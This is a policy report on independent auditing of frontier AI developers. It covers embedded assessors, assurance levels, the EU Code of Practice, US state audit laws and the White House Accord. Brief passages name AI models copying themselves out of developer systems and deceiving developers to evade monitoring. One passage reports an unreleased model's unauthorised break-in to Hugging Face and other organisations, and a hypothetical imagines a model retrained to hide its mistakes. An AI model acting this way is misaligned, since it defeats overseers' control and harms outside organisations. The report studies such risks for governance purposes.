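OpenAI says instead that an investigation found all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it uncovered a "significant breach of trust" beyond what their letter described. It denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It has not publicly said what information they mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

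Balesni and Korbak's most specific fear was that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR, but about six weeks later METR was one of the four chosen assessors. The effect on other employees is harder to judge. An embedded assessor depends on staff who volunteer awkward facts. Even if the dismissals were fully justified, employees who don't know what their colleagues did wrong can't tell which conversations with an assessor are safe. OpenAI could reduce this problem without discussing the three cases by publishing rules on what staff may tell assessors and promising not to punish anyone who follows them.

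The day before Anthropic announced its three tiers, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access.

### The other large developers

Early in 2026, Google and Meta joined Anthropic and OpenAI in an exercise that was less intrusive than embedding. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote one public report. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independent of any release, which suits models that a developer uses only internally.

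Google, Meta and xAI have also signed the White House Accord, so they have promised some independent assessment. It is unclear whether any of them, or Microsoft, has accepted embedded assessors on terms like METR's at Anthropic.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence readers can place in the auditor's conclusions. They call the grades AI Assurance Levels:

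1. Auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with limited access, and take much of what the company tells them on trust. Current outside testing is roughly at this level.
2. Auditors get more time and deeper access, and examine the organisation as well as its systems. They can compare what managers tell them with internal records and staff accounts.
3. Auditors rely much less on the company's good faith and do more to check that it hasn't hidden or altered important evidence.
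4. Auditors verify claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. This would be strong enough to support an international treaty.

The levels measure how certain an audit's conclusions are, not how safe the company is, so a level 4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a developer is reckless. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a starting point and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The top levels need technical tools that nobody has built yet, such as a way to prove that the model an auditor examined is the one the company runs.

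METR's work inside Anthropic comes closest to level 2, judging by its announced terms. METR can look at risks, incidents and company practices, use internal systems, talk to staff and publish without approval. The work falls short of level 3 because it depends on the access Anthropic grants. Six people can't confirm that the company's records are complete, and nothing in the terms suggests they could detect a determined attempt to mislead them. SecureBio's review fits level 1.

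OpenAI's programme lies between levels 1 and 2. Apollo and METR will see training records and unreleased checkpoints, which is deeper access than outside testers usually get. But each project covers an agreed subject, Apollo's lasts four months, and OpenAI chooses the employees whom Apollo may interview. Those limits are typical of level 1. Goodfire's project is hard to place on the scale because its main purpose is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. The four limited projects also don't amount to a broader audit unless someone is responsible for combining their findings and looking for subjects that none of the projects covered.

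### Auditors on the payroll

Some obstacles to outside audit, such as trade secrets, matter much less if the auditor is an employee. Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that developers should copy an arrangement common in large companies, especially banks, which corporate governance specialists describe as three lines. The teams that build and run the products form the first line and manage risks in their daily work. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, and advise and challenge the first. Internal auditors form the third line. They check whether the other two are doing their jobs, and report directly to the board.

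The reporting line matters most. At Heron's developer, a safety manager who discovered the misrouted traffic might tell the executive who had approved the shortcut, while an internal auditor would tell the directors, who could order a repair. The internal auditor could also return unannounced a month later to check whether the repair had lasted, which an outside auditor on a four-month project could not do. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers.

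He acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that its quality depends on its staff. The public also learns very little from it, because the findings go to the board. Internal auditors are therefore most useful alongside outside auditors. They can keep the records that an outside auditor will need, and the outside auditor can check whether managers have been ignoring the internal auditors.

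Anthropic's policy has some of these elements. The company regularly reviews how it implements the policy, and employees can report violations anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive outside that officer's reporting line. The board gets a quarterly update on these reports, and a director must receive any complaint about the officer. But the policy doesn't assign the internal review to a department that answers to the board. The same officer oversees the policy, approves decisions under it and interprets its wording, so Anthropic could strengthen the review considerably by giving it to someone other than the officer.

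## What does the European Union require?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them adversarially and keep them secure, but it doesn't specify who must do the testing or how often. Most of that detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code normally requires outside evaluation of a model more capable than its predecessors, but sets almost no intervals for security tests.

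### The duty and the Code

Article 55 of the Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread across the European market. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, or ten trillion trillion. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, the developer must do four things:

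- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which it must document
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission
- ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on

These duties took effect in August 2025. A developer may rely on the Code to show that it meets them until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. Following that official technical standard would give a developer a legal presumption of compliance. The Code offers less protection, because its safety chapter states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). A developer that follows neither must show the Commission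 "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

Heron's developer could therefore obey the law without following the Code if it persuaded the Commission that its own methods were adequate, but it would have to do adversarial testing either way.

### How firm is each rule?

The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. Each has measures that signatories promise to carry out, stated as what they "will" do. Some measures give examples and leave the developer to choose. The security appendix pairs each objective with a method, which a developer may replace with another that achieves the same objective if the developer justifies the change to the AI Office.

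In the table, "firm" means signatories commit to the check itself, "replaceable" means they may use an equivalent instead, and "example" means the check is one option among several.

| Check | Status | Interval or trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Full risk assessment, including model evaluations | Firm | Before release; when events materially undermine the case for accepting the risk; every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions |
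| Lighter tests, such as automated ones | Firm | At points the developer chooses, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development |
| Red-teaming of the model | Example, though Article 55 requires adversarial testing of some kind | During a full assessment |
| Tests of safeguards under attack | Firm | During a full assessment |
| Outside evaluators in the risk assessment | Firm, with two exceptions | During a full assessment |
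| Outside evaluators after release | Firm, with one exception | While the model is on the market |
| Security against defined attackers | Firm, except for models weaker than one that anyone can download | Until the developer publishes or deletes the weights |
| Outside security reviews | Replaceable | "Regular", if the company's own expertise is inadequate |
| Red-teaming of company security | Replaceable | "Frequent", as appropriate |
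| Bug bounty for public-facing software | Replaceable | None |
| Bug bounty for the model | Example | None |
| Serious-incident reports | Firm | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Assessment of the framework | Firm | Every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework or the company's adherence to it |

### What a full assessment involves

A signatory first identifies the systemic risks from its model. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large groups or powerful people. It then tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.

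The testers must try at least as hard to draw out dangerous abilities as the attackers the developer is worried about would. They must also give the model the tools customers are likely to give it. Where appropriate, they get a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, along with the model's written reasoning. Separate tests check whether the safeguards withstand jailbreaks and attempts to retrain the model. These tests must be more thorough if the decision to release the model depends heavily on the safeguards. Heron's developer was relying on a classifier to block chemical weapons requests, so it would have had to attack that classifier thoroughly.

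The Code also covers how much time to allow for evaluations, which the companies' own frameworks barely mention. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of a suitable period for most evaluations, including designing them and analysing the results. This is not a required minimum, but a developer that allowed three days would have to explain why that was enough.

If the risks are unacceptable, the signatory must not proceed. It must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and reassess the risks. Most frameworks contain no such promise to act. But the developer writes the criteria for acceptable risk and decides whether the model meets them. It must define measurable levels of capability and leave a safety margin to allow for possibilities such as people later bypassing safeguards, but the Code doesn't set the size of that margin. The nerve-agent jailbreak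 would block Heron's release only if the resulting risk were unacceptable under the developer's own criteria.

### When outsiders must test the model

Outside evaluators must test a model alongside the developer's staff, with two exceptions. The first applies if the developer can't find qualified evaluators despite starting its search early, for example by keeping a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

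The second exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the reference model. The developer compares the two models separately for each risk. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. It must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen, and the developer must not know of any other change that would materially increase the risk. A smaller, cheaper Heron could qualify, but not a more capable successor.

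The reference model usually needs to have completed a full assessment, but a model released before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve without one if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. If a reference model later loses that status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the checks it had skipped.

To count as independent, an evaluator must have no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer and must be free to reach its own conclusions. The Code does not set a fee above which an evaluator becomes dependent. METR takes no payment, so it should easily meet this test. Whether Faculty meets it is less clear, because Accenture, which owns Faculty, and Anthropic are both investing heavily in the same evaluation programme.

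After release, the developer must give an "adequate number" of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must publish its criteria for choosing them. It also promises not to sue evaluators or cut off their access because they tested the model or published their findings, as long as they meet conditions such as protecting users' data and following the developer's disclosure procedure. That procedure must not let the developer delay publication for more than 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

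These are the legal and technical safe harbours that Longpre et al. proposed in 2024, but they protect only evaluators whom the company has accepted. The 30-day limit is far more favourable to researchers than the jailbreak bounties and Anthropic's public disclosure policy, which set no limit. Anthropic may have separate terms for evaluators under the Code.

### Which thieves must the company keep out?

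Each signatory must set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should withstand. The goal must cover at least two groups defined in the glossary of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. One is outside attackers, who have almost the same resources as those at RAND's SL3 (ten professionals, several months and up to €1 million) and extensive hacking infrastructure, but no existing access to the company.

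The second group is insiders, who include senior managers, disgruntled staff, infiltrators and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the developer's systems. This is wider than Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which left out some of the company's own employees. Signatories must also cover "other expected threat actors". The Code doesn't name foreign states, so a developer could argue that it doesn't expect a state to target it, though this would be hard for OpenAI or Anthropic to argue.

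The rules for checking these defences are much looser. A developer needs an outside security review only if its own expertise is inadequate, which it judges for itself, so one with a large security department might never commission a review. The appendix calls for frequent red-teaming of networks and physical access, but doesn't mention penetration tests by name. A developer may substitute any method that achieves the objective, so a penetration test could probably replace part of the red-teaming, and a code review might replace the bug bounty for public-facing software.

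The only task for which the security appendix sets a fixed interval is checking the list of people and programs allowed to use the weights, which the company must do at least every six months. OpenAI's list of security checks has no dates, which is in keeping with the Code because the appendix sets no interval for those checks.

### Deadlines after an incident

The Code is most precise about serious incidents. The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

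- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights

The time limit for the first report starts when the developer learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved, directly or indirectly. Only exceptional circumstances excuse a late first report. The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

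If thieves copied Heron's weights through the forgotten server, the developer would have five days to report the theft. No deadline would apply if the developer's penetration testers found the route before anyone used it. The Code calls this a near miss, and it can still oblige the developer to reassess its framework or update its account of the model's risks.

### What the AI Office gets to read

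The regulator receives much more information than the public does. By the release date, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report, which explains the tests, the safeguards and the reasons for accepting the risk. The signatory may redact the report only where national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, most of the report can arrive up to 15 business days late.

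The Model Report must describe the access and resources that internal and external testers had. For each relevant evaluation, it must include at least five random samples of what the model was asked and how it answered. These details would help an official see whether a reassuring result came from a short test or a scoring error. The report must also include any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, subject to confidentiality agreements.

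The public gets only summaries, and only to the extent needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer can remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. The public might therefore not learn how long Heron's red-teamers worked, even if officials in Brussels know.

### How OpenAI applies the Code

OpenAI presents its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the document it maintains under the Code. The framework follows the Code's structure, but its wording of several rules is looser.

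Under the Code, a signatory must give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It may skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting on the world have not changed, if a more capable model will be on the market in less than a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer for every risk. OpenAI promises only to decide every six months whether to update, and its version of the first exception requires only that capabilities have not "materially" changed.

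Suppose retraining left Heron no more capable but more inclined to hide its mistakes. The first exception would not apply under the Code, but it could under OpenAI's wording. OpenAI separately promises an update if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, so a severe change should still lead to a new report, though a modest one might not.

Under the Code, OpenAI's assessment of its framework every 12 months must cover both whether the framework is adequate and whether the company followed it. OpenAI promises to draft and carry out a plan to correct any lapses it finds, but doesn't promise to publish them.

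The widest gap concerns outside evaluators. The Code requires them unless an exception applies, while OpenAI's framework treats them as optional. OpenAI signed the Code, so its commitments still apply despite the looser wording in its summary. But someone who read only the summary would underestimate what OpenAI has agreed to do.

### Who has signed

As of August 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 organisations that have signed the whole Code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

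Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. Any of them that offers a model with systemic risk in the EU must still comply with Article 55 and demonstrate its compliance by other means. The Commission would then have to judge those means without being able to hold the company to the Code's detailed commitments.

The safety chapter matters only to developers of the most advanced models, so the length of the list is a poor guide to how many companies the chapter affects. The chapter's chairs assumed that five to 15 companies would fall under it. They warned that the training threshold could soon cover hundreds of models, many of them no longer at the frontier, and urged the Commission to revise the threshold.

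### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these duties during their first year. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective steps and impose fines since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, according to the compliance site RiskTemplate (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, 3% would be €600 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation.

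The Commission can also take a model off the market. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters on 11 September that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents before.

So far, the known uses of these powers are requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August, while *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Commission sent one set of requests to developers of advanced models, about security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other to more than 30 companies that had not published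 adequate summaries of their training data.

The EU AI Office questioned companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about safety after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a report by Euronews, links the questions to the Hugging Face breach and to an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the questions covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

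*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It may not, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before their release, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. However, Article 55 covers risks that stem from development, and the Code requires signatories to track serious incidents throughout a model's life. If the Act is read to exclude unreleased models, the EU's rules would offer little protection against accidents during testing.

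A request for information is an early step. It must set a deadline and state that false or incomplete answers can lead to a fine. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced any such evaluation, fine or recall under these rules.

Testing a frontier model also takes specialist staff and secure computers. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German news site Heise. When the Code appeared in 2025, its chairs recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people. They also advised the Commission to copy Britain's AI Security Institute, which had hired experts from the leading developers by recruiting quickly and offering pay that was unusually high for government.

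## What do the United States and other governments require?

California and New York require large frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and Illinois will add a yearly independent audit from 2028. No American law on frontier AI requires developers to red-team their models or hire penetration testers. The federal government has no similar law and relies on voluntary arrangements, although a critic of its testing programme argues that developers had little choice.

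### What California makes developers promise

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mostly requires large developers to describe what they do, rather than to test their models or submit to audits. Each must publish a framework explaining how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and the protection of unreleased model weights. The list doesn't mention red-teaming, penetration tests or bug bounties, and the law sets no minimum for any of the ten subjects. A developer could probably satisfy the clause on third parties by writing that it hires them when its executives see a need, which is close to what OpenAI's framework provides.

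SB 53 then requires the developer to implement and comply with the framework it wrote. If Heron's developer promised that outsiders would red-team each model for 20 days but ended the work after three, California's Attorney General could sue. If it had promised only "appropriate" red-teaming, he would have little to enforce. The developer can also change its promise without anyone's permission, but it must publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

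A large developer that releases a new or substantially modified model must also publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. These summaries matter because developers don't have to publish reports on unreleased models, but the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

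SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Heron's system card contains a false statement about the classifier. The developer's defence would depend on what the people who wrote the card knew and whether they should have checked with the engineers.

Employees responsible for addressing critical safety incidents get some protection if they report a serious danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone in the company with power to act. Reports to outside evaluators aren't on that list, so an engineer who volunteers unfavorable information to an embedded assessor would need protection from another source.

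### Who has to comply?

SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning, which is ten times the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a chemical weapon.

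Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic report on each model and report serious incidents, but the penalty clause names only large developers. Legislators used a revenue test to spare small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. The test also exempts a well-funded laboratory with a powerful model and few customers from writing a framework.

### New York dropped its audit requirement

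As introduced, New York's RAISE Act went further and would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, but legislators removed that duty, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing further changes with the legislature. She signed the amendments, which aligned it with California's law, on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

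The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) repeats California's ten subjects almost word for word, but it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them, which leaves less room for a vague answer than California's "approaches". New York also has a specialised regulator, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that large developers will fund. MultiState reports that the department may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could demand more information about tests without passing another statute.

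| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Duty to test | No test specified; the developer must follow its own framework | As in California | As in California |
| Duty to describe | Framework, plus a report on each new model | As in California, with the framework "in detail" | As in California |
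| Duty to be audited | None | None | Every year |
| Security of unreleased weights | Describe practices | Describe practices | Describe practices |
| Report of a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report if there is imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

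New York's penalties, as listed by BillTrack50, include a fine of $3 million, which is about 80 minutes' revenue for a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. A developer that commits several violations could pay more, but the threat of publicity and a court case probably matters more than the fine.

### A theft that nobody has to report

The three states set short deadlines for incident reports but define a critical safety incident narrowly. It can be any of the following:

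- unauthorised access to the weights, or tampering with or theft of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Of the American states' reporting requirements, only the deception clause applies before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied Heron's weights, the Code of Practice's five-day deadline would apply in the EU, but the developer would not have to file an incident report with the states unless the theft led to death, injury or a catastrophe. By then a warning would be much less useful, since the thieves would have had time to remove the model's safeguards.

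In California, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. In New York and Illinois, it has 72 hours from when it knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so it can't delay the deadline by prolonging its investigation.

Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents directly to the states, but the narrow definition of an incident excludes most of what outsiders find. The customer who saw another firm's contracts could not report that way, nor could someone who discovered the nerve-agent jailbreak before anyone had used it to cause harm. The laws don't require vulnerability disclosure programmes or safe harbour for researchers. Each developer must give the public a way to contact it but doesn't have to reply.

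### How Illinois will audit developers

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act uses California's definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. It requires every large developer to retain an auditor annually, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

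The developer chooses the auditor. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay a fee, but can't make it depend on the result. The act doesn't limit how much of an auditor's business may come from a single client or how many years it may serve that client, so an auditor could still earn most of its income from one developer and worry about losing the contract.

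The audit covers compliance with the act's rules on frameworks, public reports and honest statements. Those rules oblige a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor must check whether the developer has kept the commitments in it. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have enough authority. In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material departures and recommend improvements where needed.

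The act doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the framework is strict enough or to test the model herself, so Heron's developer could receive a favourable audit even if the nerve-agent jailbreak still worked.

The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may make her read them on its premises and restrict her notes and copies. The act doesn't expressly mention interviews with staff or access to the model, so her right to either will depend on whether "materials" covers them.

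Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. Readers will learn the auditor's method, the kinds of information reviewed, how the auditor handled conflicts of interest and who took part. Current agreements between assessors and developers don't guarantee all of this. However, the developer makes the redactions, to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit.

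State officials might see no more than the public does. The developer must send them the redacted copy, and under the act the version they can request also comes "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted copy officials hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected them to obtain some. But the act doesn't clearly entitle officials to demand one, and they would have difficulty judging a contested redaction without seeing the redacted text.

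The act sets no deadline for auditors to finish, so the first public reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later. Starting in January 2027, developers must file a disclosure statement with the state and protect whistleblowers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The clauses on incident reports give no later start date, so they appear to apply from then as well.

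Under the version of the Illinois bill that the Senate passed, a developer can be fined for failing to have an audit. An unfavourable audit is not itself an offence, but any breach the auditor describes may be one. The Attorney General, the only official who can sue, automatically receives the redacted report. The audit therefore partly serves to collect evidence for the state, although the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

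### California prepares a supply of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about the people who would carry out such work. Under SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), by 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must set up a way to designate "independent verification organizations". These are auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and identifying suitable methods for doing so.

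Applicants will have to explain their qualifications, benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical staff, manage conflicts of interest and stay free of the assessed company's control. The organisations may charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing an organisation that take account of misrepresentation, poor records and lapses in cybersecurity. These procedures provide a useful way to remove bad auditors, which Illinois lacks because it has no list of approved ones.

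SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit, although Ramos's report on the two laws is headlined *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The bill's main incentive applies in court. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case. A careful company might pay for one to show a jury that it took precautions.

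SB 813 distinguishes assessing risk from checking compliance. It defines an audit as an examination of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. An organisation can receive designation for its ability to assess risks without carrying out compliance audits.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The two laws could also help Illinois indirectly, because an auditor that California has designated could cite the designation as evidence of the competence Illinois requires, although Illinois doesn't have to accept it.

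### Federal testing and the White House Accord

In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order called *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes the order as focused on voluntary preclearance, in which developers let the government examine models before release. OpenAI proposed mandatory pre-release evaluation the same month, but the order doesn't require it.

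Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argues that the programme quickly became compulsory in practice. Its author worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and states that the essay doesn't represent OpenAI's views. He reports that the administration revoked public access to Fable, then Anthropic's latest model, over security fears, and that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Developers didn't know what standard they had to meet, and the testing programme was classified. He adds that staff at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates models, were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

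This is one critic's account, written during the dispute. If it is right, the federal government delayed products without any published test, while the states with published rules have no general power to stop a release. A company can at least argue against a written rule, but when officials ask it to wait, it may not know what evidence would change their minds.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. National Law Review describes its four layers of control:

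1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment. It looks for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and for models that break into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks whether those controls work and whether the company has fixed the problems it found.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, monitoring and detection.
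4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The structure resembles the three lines that Schuett recommends, with an outside auditor added. It covers more than the Illinois audit, because the external auditor checks whether the controls work as well as whether the company followed its rules. But the Accord has no legal force or penalties, and no agency supervises it. It doesn't define independence, set a method or interval, or require anyone to publish the results. A signatory could hire a friendly firm for a week, keep the report private and still claim to have met its commitment. The text does suggest that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later.

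### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make independent audits mandatory nationally. Its House sponsors are Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, an independent organisation would have to determine that a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at acceptable levels. The bill would also require developers to publish reports on their models and disclose safety incidents.

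The bill would require a stronger audit than Illinois does, because the auditor would have to judge the protocols themselves. OpenAI supports the audit clause but hasn't endorsed the whole bill. In mid-September the bill was still before lawmakers.

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about how much power the government should have over model releases. According to Khan, OpenAI wants CAISI to evaluate models before release but not to have the power to block them, and would let a developer proceed if CAISI missed its deadline. Anthropic has proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse a release if the model failed.

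### Britain, China and South Korea

Britain has the most established voluntary system. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before and after release, including by trying to get past their safeguards. Developers provide access by agreement. No statute on frontier AI requires them to cooperate or lets the institute block a release, so its influence depends on its expertise and on developers' wish to keep working with it. The institute publishes some of its findings but keeps much of its work private, which lets companies share sensitive information more freely.

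Under rules in force since August 2023, China requires a company whose generative AI service is available to the public and could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Technical guidance from 2024 sets a numerical pass mark, which the American state laws lack. Human reviewers ask the model at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The questions mainly concern prohibited content, including political content, so a high score is little evidence of whether someone could use the model to build a weapon.

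South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. For models above the government's training threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. They must also maintain a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results of this work to the science ministry. The duty to assess risk is more direct than California's duty to describe an approach, but the act doesn't require the kind of independent audit Illinois has chosen. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

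### Is it too early to make audits compulsory?

Self-reporting is weak because the company decides what to look for and what to disclose. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes compulsory audits as the next step after laws that rely on developers' own documents. Voluntary audits can't fully replace compulsory ones, because a developer can end them when the findings become embarrassing. A legal duty also spares careful companies from choosing between an expensive audit and keeping up with a rival that skips it.

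Khan objects that the necessary methods and institutions don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control or how far AI is speeding up its own development, and no certified group of assessors. She is analyzing OpenAI's federal proposal, but Illinois has a similar problem. Its act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", while Brundage and colleagues found no accepted criteria detailed enough for frontier AI.

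The objection is much stronger against the FRONTIER Act's audit than against the Illinois one, because the FRONTIER Act's auditor must decide whether risk is acceptable, which requires a reliable way to measure it. The Illinois auditor checks whether a company ran the tests it promised, and needs only access to its records and some technical knowledge. Illinois can start these easier audits now, as long as nobody treats the result as proof that the model is safe.

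A compliance audit gives developers a reason to promise less. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the four penetration tests a year that its framework promised, but can check almost nothing if the framework promises only "regular" testing. Having to publish reasons for material changes discourages a company from deleting its firmest promises, but not from writing vague ones in the first place. Illinois could reduce this problem by requiring every framework to include a few minimum tests.

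Khan also notes that OpenAI's proposed audit would test whether a developer complies with its own framework, but not whether its public reports are complete or its redactions proper. The Illinois audit is slightly better, because the auditor sees the unredacted documents and must check compliance with, among other rules, the one that limits redactions to what is necessary. In principle, the auditor could therefore criticise a developer for redacting too much, although the developer would be able to redact that report too.

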